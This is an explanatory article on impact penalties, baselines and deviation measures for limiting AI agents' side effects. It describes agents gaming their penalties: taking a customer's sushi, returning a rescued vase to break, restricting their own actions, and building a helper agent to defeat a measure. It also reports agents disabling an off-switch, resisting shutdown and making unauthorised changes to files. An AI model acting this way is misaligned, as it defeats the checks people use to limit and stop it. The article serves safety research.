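# Impact Penalties and Bounded Tasks for AI Agents

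## Side effects and the idea of a bounded agent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, and those actions can cause many changes that the goal does not require. These changes are called *side effects*. An *impact penalty* is a deduction from the agent's score that grows with the amount of change the agent causes. A *bounded task* is an assignment with limits on what people ask the agent to do and what they let it use. Impact penalties and bounded tasks are both meant to produce an agent that does its job and otherwise leaves the world roughly as it was.

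The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designers reward the robot only for moving the box. Without any malfunction, the robot will probably knock the vase over to save even a tiny amount of time, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks.

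The designers could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better. They called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding harm to others, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no prevention.

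The robot of 2016 was fictional, but the same fault now occurs in agents that handle files and email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mentions a user who asks for a tidier desktop and an assistant that deletes all the files. It addresses the problem with a written instruction rather than a formula, telling models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven frontier models worked through 201 simulated office tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs.

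### The formal parts

Most work on impact penalties describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment: where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as a step to the left. State and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *reward* r is a number attached to each state, and the *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later reward count for less. The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the discounted sum

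r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. The difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, no-op) is how much expected return the agent gains or loses by taking action a instead of doing nothing. In a gridworld, a toy environment where the agent moves from square to square, the no-op is one of the available actions. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed several impact measures, pointed out on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning in the real world. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive.

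A small difference in return is enough to make the robot break the vase. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot earns a reward of 1 when the box arrives, the straight path takes five steps, and the path around the vase takes seven. The straight path then has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the detour has a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. The robot therefore breaks the vase to gain about 0.125.

An impact penalty changes that sum. In its general form the agent maximises

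r(s) − λ·d(s, b)

where b is the *baseline*, the real or hypothetical state of the world that serves as the comparison point, d is the *deviation measure*, a formula for how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and λ is the *penalty strength*. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the same thing as U = u − μR and added a precaution. They put a ceiling on the task score u and none on the penalty R, so that no enormous success at the task could pay for an enormous impact. The formula is still under development: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs.

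In the room example, suppose a moved box counts as a deviation of 0.2, a broken vase adds 1, and the penalty, λ times the total deviation, is applied once at the end. The straight path is then worth 0.656 − 1.2λ and the detour 0.531 − 0.2λ. If λ is above 0.125, the robot takes the detour around the vase. If λ is above about 2.66, it stays where it is, because the penalty for moving the box exceeds the reward from the detour.

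### Why "change little" might be easier to specify than "do no harm"

Impact penalties target change rather than harm because it is hard to list every harm an agent should avoid. Armstrong and Levinstein consider goals that look innocent, such as filtering the spam in one account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue them in the expected way, but a very powerful one could also stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The usual remedy is to add conditions, such as bans on killing people, imprisoning them or reducing their happiness. But as the system becomes more powerful, it can do more things that nobody thought to exclude. A low-impact agent, which does its task while changing as little else as possible, would filter a few more messages and stop there, even if the list of conditions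 was incomplete. Krakovna called this approach "minimalistic value alignment" on AXRP.

The hope rests on a distinction between value-neutral and value-laden measures. One can compute a value-neutral measure, such as the number of objects a robot has moved, from facts about the world alone. A value-laden measure, such as the amount of damage the robot has done, also depends on what people care about, which is long and intricate to write down. In *Safe impact measure*, an encyclopedia entry from 2015, Yudkowsky argued that "impact on everything people care about" is complicated but lies wholly inside "impact on everything", which may be simple to measure, so keeping the total impact small would keep theQuantity people care about small too. He also had the intuition that if aliens with quite different values solved this problem for themselves, their measure would probably be safe by human standards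 as well.

The obvious impact penalties fail because every action affects everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so counting the particles an action affects gives the same total for every action. Adding up how far the particles move also fails, because weather is chaotic and a sneeze eventually shifts air masses across the planet. A penalty equal for all actions gives the agent no reason to choose one over another.

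Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that their real target was "no important impact", and tried to achieve it by counting only changes that could be predicted beforehand. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which changes the voter's mood and tips a very close election. The consequence is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so it should not count. This rule excludes unpredictable effects on elections or the weather, but it does not handle a case from Armstrong's later work that Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. An AI notices that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance and that in a billion years the planets' orbits will differ as a result. The shift is predictable and, measured by the mass displaced, far larger than the effect of killing every human being, so someone has to specify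 in the measure that people matter more than orbits.

Krakovna has come to a similar view. She said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-neutral and useful, and gave the example of a robot tipping a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill is a loss only if the water was special in some way, which can't be determined from the physical event alone.

So the strong form of the hope looks wrong, but a weaker form is still plausible, in which an impact measure needs some information about human values but much less than a full account of them. Naiff and Goel gave several reasons to believe it. A measure can err on the side of caution, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe. It can also use crude proxies. The disappearance of the Moon would be a good sign of high impact even for someone with no interest in the Moon, because so much else would change with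 it. And people with different values often agree about how large an impact is. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, a designer could use the highest estimate.

These are arguments, not experimental results, and the last suggestion seems doubtful on a large scale. Almost any change matters a great deal to someone among eight billion people, so an agent that deferred to all such people would do very little.

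### Limits on effects, on optimisation and on the assignment

People often speak of a "limited" or "bounded" AI without saying what the limit applies to. It may apply to the agent's effects, to how hard the agent optimises, or to what people ask and permit it to do. A story about a cauldron, which Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* borrows from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, shows how these come apart. (Arbital was a wiki with many articles on AI alignment.)

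A broomstick has orders to fill a cauldron before one o'clock. Its score is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise. The task is narrow, with one cauldron, one deadline and an easily reached top score, but nothing limits how hard the broomstick optimises, and it floods the workshop. It maximises expected score, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always makes success slightly more probable, so it keeps fetching water.

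If the rule instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, the broomstick no longer has a reason to go on forever, and Arbital counts this as a properly bounded task. But the rule still accepts a plan that floods the workshop, since that also fills the cauldron, and even one that fills the cauldron and destroys the world at two o'clock. To exclude such plans, the designer needs to limit the plan's effects, which is the purpose of the impact penalty.

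A deployed agent's assignment can be limited in both task scope and authority. *Task scope* covers the goal, permitted effects, resources, time and stopping condition of one job. *Authority* covers the data and tools the agent may use and the actions it may take. A *bounded agent* has limited scope and limited authority, whereas a *broadly delegated agent* has an open-ended goal and wide discretion over means. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky found narrow assignments attractive partly because an agent with a small job may need only limited material and intellectual powers.

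An agent can exceed its authority without having much impact. Opening a confidential file without permission changes almost nothing in the world, so an impact penalty for it would be very small. An agent can also have a large impact while staying within its authority. The assistant that empties the desktop, for example, may have had full permission to delete files. Impact penalties and limits on authority also work differently. A penalty is part of the agent's objective, and is only as good as the agent's estimate of its impact. Withholding a system's password keeps the agent out whatever its objective, provided it has no way to get the password.

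### When a side effect is catastrophic

The same formula covers a broken vase and the end of civilisation, and Krakovna regards many of the feared AI catastrophes as very large side effects. It helps to define where a bad outcome becomes catastrophic, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proposed a definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026).

Theorists usually measure an agent against the best possible result, which is of little use here because an agent can fall well short of the best and still do good. Others measure against the worst possible result, which a capable and malicious agent would bring about. But the common worry is about an agent with no malice whose goal leaves out most of what people want. People who cut down a rainforest greatly harm the animals in it, though much less than if they had set out to torture them.

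Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. *Baseline value*, V∅, is the expected return, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent and human activity simply continues. *Orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events that has no connection with those preferences. More exactly, it is a random sequence of states, statistically independent of the designer's true reward, with the simplest distribution there is, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. A performance V is then *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

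V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

At η = 0, this includes any outcome no better than having no agent. At η = 1, the agent has eliminated all of the present world's advantage over an arbitrary one. The robot that knocks over the vase has done damage because it leaves value below the baseline, but the loss is a negligible fraction of the gap between baseline and orthogonal value.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline is the higher of the two, which there are good reasons to expect in normal cases. People have long been changing the world to suit themselves and will continue to do so. They also evolved to fit the world, for example by coming to depend on the oxygen in the air. The definition expresses the 2016 remark about the already arranged room as a quantity.

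A gridworld of 48 by 48 squares provides a numerical example. One square is the most desirable and another the least, and reward depends on the distance to each. When the agent becomes available, the world is already fairly near the desirable square, and without the agent it would tend to drift closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, since a path unrelated to the two special squares is as likely to pass near the bad one as near the good one. A performance of 3.9 would thus be 0.5-catastrophic. The paper calls its settings arbitrary, and the example does not resemble a real catastrophe.

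One example uses the computer game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A human has spent a long time on a city when an AI arrives to help. The world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. One very simple distribution fills every cell at random, and another leaves nothing but air. Neither contains a street or a park, so at orthogonal value the city is gone. The random version takes 12 symbols of the programming language Python. The argument is that no program so short could describe a decent building, or the giant spider-shaped buildings that this designer dreads, so orthogonal value is still far above the worst case. This argument is informal and depends on the choice of language, though the languages in which it fails would be strange.

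On this account, an agent needs skill to cause a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026), which uses an earlier version of the definition, gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps its existing software. If it acts at random, it may cause minor disruptions, but it would need real competence to get even one code change accepted. The danger comes from a very capable agent that pursues a *proxy reward*, an objective that only approximates what its designers want. The paper proves that, under its conditions, an objective safe enough for such an agent would require a prohibitive amount of information about human preferences. The theorem concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes. A penalty with a hypothetical baseline also depends on what would have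 happened without the agent, so the theorem may not cover it.

The agent can't use the definition directly, because it refers to the designer's true preferences, and an agent that knew those would not need a penalty. But the definition does show how much a penalty has to achieve. To prevent catastrophe, an impact measure has to give a high score to any course of action that would deprive people of most of what they have built, though it can miss some broken vases. Even a crude measure should detect the razing of a city block by block. But a crude measure can also fail to identify a catastrophe, as in the example of the Earth's orbit, where one ranked the death of everyone below a slight movement of the planets.

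## What the agent's effects are compared with

The baseline determines which changes count against the agent. Researchers have mostly used three: the state in which the agent started, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Researchers introduced the later baselines because the earlier ones gave agents an incentive to behave absurdly.

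### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This works in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, but most places change on their own. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions the hands of a clock, which change the world from its starting state whatever the agent does.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a gridworld that represents a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. The belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It needs the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

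If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats it and no later state can contain it, which is a large deviation from the starting state. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the dish still exists, so the deviation is smaller. Both routes earn 50 points, so any positive λ makes the agent take away the customer's meal. This is *interference*, where the agent stops a change it did not cause in order to lower its measured impact.

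### The world without the agent

The obvious fix is to compare the world with what it would have become without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which nobody ever successfully switches the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the likely state of the world if the signal arrives with the likely state if it does not. But people whose AI failed to start would probably try again, so the comparison world might soon contain an active AI.

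Later researchers mostly use a simpler version, the *inaction baseline*, in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step. The two baselines can differ, since people may walk around a robot that is standing still. But both solve the sushi problem, because the customer eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effect term, and checks whether any policy scores better than the baseline policy. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Their method gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent removed the sushi in every episode, because letting it be eaten would rule out later tasks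 involving it. With an inaction baseline, which excludes tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agent never removed it. In a version that estimated the bonus with a small neural network, the baseline reduced the removal rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

The inaction baseline has a different fault, which the 2018 paper showed in another gridworld. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. After the rescue, the vase is intact in the actual world but will soon be broken in the baseline world, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every remaining step. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the 50 points. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions, in this case the effect that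 people wanted.

An example with invented numbers shows why a larger λ does not help. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 without the agent. The agent moves it to safety at step 2, and if the agent then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 7. The deviation is 1 for each step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. An agent that leaves the vase safe is penalized for steps 2 to 20 and finishes with 50 − 19λ. An agent that puts it back is penalized only for steps 2 to 6 and finishes with 50 − 5λ. Putting it back is therefore better for every positive λ, although an agent with no penalty would have no reason to do so. Above λ = 10, the agent does best to ignore the vase.

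### One step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once, when it removes the vase. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

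They also pointed out that each baseline assumes a reason why the world is worth preserving. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged things well, and the inaction baseline makes sense if processes already under way will arrange them well. The stepwise baseline makes sense if people keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

The plain stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers can fix this with an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. They run one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state after a no-op, then compare the two. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives a penalty when it puts the vase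 on the belt.

An off-switch example from Turner and colleagues shows how much a one-step comparison can underestimate impact. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The penalty depends on how much reward the agent could still earn from a goal that pays 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second, so it could still earn 249. A one-step comparison therefore puts the impact of disabling the switch at 1. In a rollout, the agent does nothing at both steps and shuts down, so the impact is 250. In their experiments, an agent limited to the one-step comparison disabled the switch, and an agent with nine-step rollouts did not.

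Their rollouts compare the two futures at a single later moment and miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the differences at all later steps, multiplying the weight by a discount factor γ at each step. If γ is 0.9, a vase that breaks two steps later counts for 81% as much as one that breaks at once, and a vase that breaks 44 steps later counts for about 1%, so an agent with this penalty has little reason to avoid slow damage.

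A revised version of the 2018 paper tested all three baselines, each with several deviation measures. One measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder or impossible to reach, and attainable utility tracks how much reward the agent could still collect from other goals.

| Baseline | Sushi: does the agent take the dish? | Vase: does the agent put it back? |
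|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes with relative reachability and attainable utility, no with unreachability | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | No | No |

The exceptions have simple explanations. In the restaurant, the agent can never return to the starting state, so unreachability gives the maximum penalty whatever the agent does and doesn't affect its choice. In the vase world, some measures ignore reversible changes, so taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. One version of attainable utility also sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because the learning had not converged.

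The failures are better evidence than the successes. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, so the combinations that failed did so even at the best strength tested. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The successful combinations were tuned with that hidden score, which a designer outside a gridworld would not have, and their agents had a perfect model of what the no-op would do. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their gridworlds. The agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the one with the stepwise baseline did neither.

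### Open doors and moving cars

The 2018 experiments favoured the stepwise baseline, but two years later Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it because of cases like this one. An agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout, and the agent is penalised. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then shuts the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Shutting it takes an extra step and delays the reward, so the agent leaves it open. The inaction baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed at home and the vase had remained intact, so the agent has a reason to shut the door.

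*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a more serious version. An agent drives along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing means rolling on at constant speed and hitting the pedestrian. The agent already received a penalty for that collision when it accelerated. It may now receive another for braking, because braking departs from the baseline.

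In other cases, doing nothing is dangerous from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent driving on a motorway, where taking no action will probably cause a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore compares every steering movement with a crash. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Such a baseline can also leave real damage unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would otherwise have crashed.

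Rollouts have a similar weakness, because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action. As Lindner and colleagues noted, an agent considering a jump can't include the landing in its plan, so the rollout shows a fall. They suggested that the rollout follow the agent's actual policy.

A designer could replace the no-op with a safe default, such as following the road, but someone would have to work out a default for each job. Vika explained in the discussion under the post that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to exclude effects that the agent did not cause, and impact measures generally try to avoid the detailed human input needed to say what should happen. On a motorway, some such input seems unavoidable. The default could be to hand control to a person. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent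 against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy meant this as a standard of performance rather than impact, but for a car with an alert driver, handing over control would also be a much safer default than letting go of the wheel.

### Plans that are inconsistent over time

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that impact penalties can make an agent inconsistent over time whichever of the three baselines the designer picks. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices.

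In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. Its penalty depends on how well it could pursue another goal, reaching a red button, which it does not intend to do. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, and the direct path to the blue one brings it within three. Under the starting-state or inaction baseline, it is compared with a robot that stays at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the red-button goal is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in the baseline and 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the nearest point of the path. The robot is penalized for the difference, although it only walks past the red button. It could avoid most of the penalty with a detour of 46 steps. But if it could easily prevent itself from moving south for a while, it would have a reason to do so, even though it was never going to move south. The red button would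 again be seven turns away, and the penalty would disappear.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure rather than the baseline. The problem arises when the penalty depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, because the agent can then lower the penalty by removing some of them. If the measure compares only states, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent has no reason to restrict its own actions. Even this has a loophole, because a state can include a restriction on the agent, such as a jammed wheel that leaves a robot unable to move south. A better baseline would not solve this problem, but the baseline does matter for a related trick. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an agent that builds a second agent can defeat any measure paired with the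 stepwise baseline.

### Wanted and unwanted corrections

When an agent shuts the door behind it or puts the vase back on the belt, it is undoing an effect of its own action. It should shut the door, which it opened only to get to the store, but it should not put the vase back, because keeping the vase safe was the task. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo both effects, and the stepwise baseline gives it a reason to undo neither. The starting-state baseline happens to give the right answer in both cases, since the door was shut and the vase was whole, but it also makes the agent take the customer's sushi. None of the three distinguishes wanted corrections from unwanted ones, because none contains information about the task's purpose.

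In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed putting that information into the task reward. They would keep the inaction baseline but reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, rather than once on completion. In the numerical example above, the agent would get 1 point for each step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single 50 points. Rescuing the vase and leaving it safe is then worth 20 − 19λ, rescuing it and putting it back is worth 6 − 5λ, and doing nothing is worth 4. The agent keeps the vase safe if λ is below about 0.84 and otherwise leaves it on the belt, but it never rescues the vase and then smashes it.

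Lindner and colleagues made three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent instead earns reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, since people want a low-impact agent partly so that they can stop it.

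Vika also suggested a hybrid for tasks with occasional rewards, which uses the inaction baseline but restarts it from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the store, the agent hasn't earned a reward yet, so it still has a reason to shut the door. The hybrid handles both examples, but it depends on when the rewards come. If the designer also rewarded the agent for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would lose its reason to shut it.

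Naiff and Goel would compare a whole plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent could then undo recent effects, such as an open door, but would have no reason to reverse old ones that people have since come to rely on. The vase problem remains within that period, and the penalty doesn't count harm that appears after the period ends. Lindner and colleagues preferred a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave the effects of reaching the goal in place, but could undo its other effects. This matches the distinction between the vase and the door, but it needs a correct graph and a task with a definite goal.

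*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) changes the timing of the penalty instead. The total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, so an agent that makes a temporary mess and cleans it up incurs no penalty. This works well for the open door. With an inaction baseline, however, the agent would still incur a penalty for a vase that is safe at the end, so it would still have a reason to smash the vase.

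Chance makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the agent not to stop the person on those occasions, and not to break the vase itself on the others. This requires comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can make this comparison by replaying the same random events, but it is unclear how to make it outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probabilities instead, because in a chaotic world a single imagined history soon differs from the real one whatever the agent does. But an agent that always stopped the person, and broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.

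Measuring harm instead of impact still requires a choice of baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out one standard account, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so judging harm requires a view of what would have happened otherwise.

Recent work has not settled on a replacement. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring the actions of AI agents, lets a contract specify the no-op. An action has a side effect if, compared with that no-op, it changes a listed part of the outside world, such as a financial ledger or a production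 system, and the agent can't reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. This works well for an agent deciding whether to issue a refund, where doing nothing has an obvious meaning. But if an agent is halfway through moving a company's database, stopping may be the most damaging thing it could do, so the contract's writers would have to specify a safer default.

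## How the size of an effect is measured

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the deviation measure determines how far the actual world is from it. A poor measure causes trouble even with a perfect baseline. Under one natural measure, for example, an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would receive no additional penalty for then setting the kitchen on fire.

Researchers have proposed four main measures. The oldest compares descriptions of the world. The other three, unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, compare what the agent could still do in the world.

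### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein called their proposal "twenty billion questions". The designer picks millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds fall into the same cell if every variable has the same value in both. Every action moves some particles, but with this *coarse-graining*, a slight movement of atoms usually leaves the world in the same cell.

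The penalty depends on how much the AI changes the probability of each cell. If X is the event that the AI switches on, and V is one complete set of values for the variables, the penalty is

R = the maximum over all V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works with its own estimate of R. The definitions can be rough. The designer could define the stock exchange's closing numbers as whatever signal arrives along a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, which would still put that world in a different cell. But the designer has to leave out variables too closely tied to the AI. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal its presence, while the whole county's consumption would be acceptable if the AI's share was small enough.

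The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that an AI already in control of the world could set them all to any values, so the penalty has to work before the AI gains that control.

Taken literally, the formula can miss a large effect. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 cells, and that the AI's plan would make it equally likely to fall into any of 1,000 entirely different cells. No cell's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001, although the two sets of cells don't overlap. Because R measures only the largest change in any one cell's probability, it is large when an AI makes the future predictable but can be small when an AI replaces one uncertain future with another. Adding up the changes over all cells would detect both effects, and Armstrong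 and Levinstein suggested that softer versions of the formula might work.

Comparing descriptions also does not measure how an action affects what can happen next, and a different formula would not fix this. A robot that pushes a box one square into a corner, where nobody can get it out again, changes the description as much as one that pushes it one square across an open floor.

### Counting the states that remain

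The *reachability* of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best available route. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

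*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state b from the actual state s:

d(s, b) = 1 − Reach(s, b)

This measure fails in the omelette example. Once the agent has broken an egg, it can't get back to a world with whole eggs, so d is at its maximum of 1 and nothing else the agent does can raise it.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018 to fix this. It looks at every possible state x and averages the losses in reachability:

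d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. States that have become easier to reach count as 0.

A small example, which extends one of theirs, shows how relative reachability differs from unreachability. A room has three positions for the agent and two vases, each either whole or broken, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The agent can walk freely and can break a vase but can't mend one. The example sets γ = 1 and uses the untouched room as the baseline, from which the agent can reach all 12 states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 6 states in which that vase is whole, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 6/12 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only the 3 states in which both are broken, so the penalty is 9/12 = 0.75. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase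 would not lower its penalty by sparing the other.

Relative reachability depends on which states the agent loses, not only on how many. Suppose that in the baseline a visitor would have broken the left vase, while in the actual world the left vase is whole and the agent has broken the right one. The agent can reach 6 states in either world. But it can no longer reach 3 of the states it could have reached from the baseline, those with the left vase broken and the right one whole, so the measure is 0.25. This is why Krakovna and colleagues did not use *empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Empowerment can stay the same when the agent destroys one set of options and gains another of equal size.

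The formula still misjudges the size of some effects. Each broken vase halves the number of states that remain, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth. An agent that had already broken nine vases would have almost no reason to spare the rest. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so replacing one of the two vases in the example with a dead leaf that the agent could crush would not change the numbers. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring some information about human values back into the measure.

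Large worlds are harder still, because the agent can rarely return to exactly the same state. The version of the measure in the 2018 paper's appendix therefore gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but someone then has to define similarity. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay in which Alexander Turner introduced attainable utility, made this one of its main objections to relative reachability. It argued that the method needs a sensible representation of the world's states and a perfect way of measuring the distance between them.

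### The box in the corner

Krakovna and colleagues used a gridworld to test how the measures respond to the size of an effect. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent can also take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right, where it can still be moved.

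Both routes are irreversible in the strict sense. After the longer route, the agent can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting position exactly. An unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum for both routes, so the agent takes the short one. With relative reachability, pushing the box into the corner gets a larger penalty because it rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

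The results matched this reasoning with all three baselines. On a scale where 1 means taking the safe route and 0 means leaving the box in the corner, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1. The researchers chose the best of eight penalty strengths for each combination, so a badly chosen λ does not explain why unreachability failed.

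### What the agent could still achieve

*Attainable utility* replaces the list of states with a list of goals. The designer picks n reward functions, called auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, Vᵢ(s) is the return the agent could expect if it dropped its task in state s and pursued that goal as well as possible. The measure is the average change:

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

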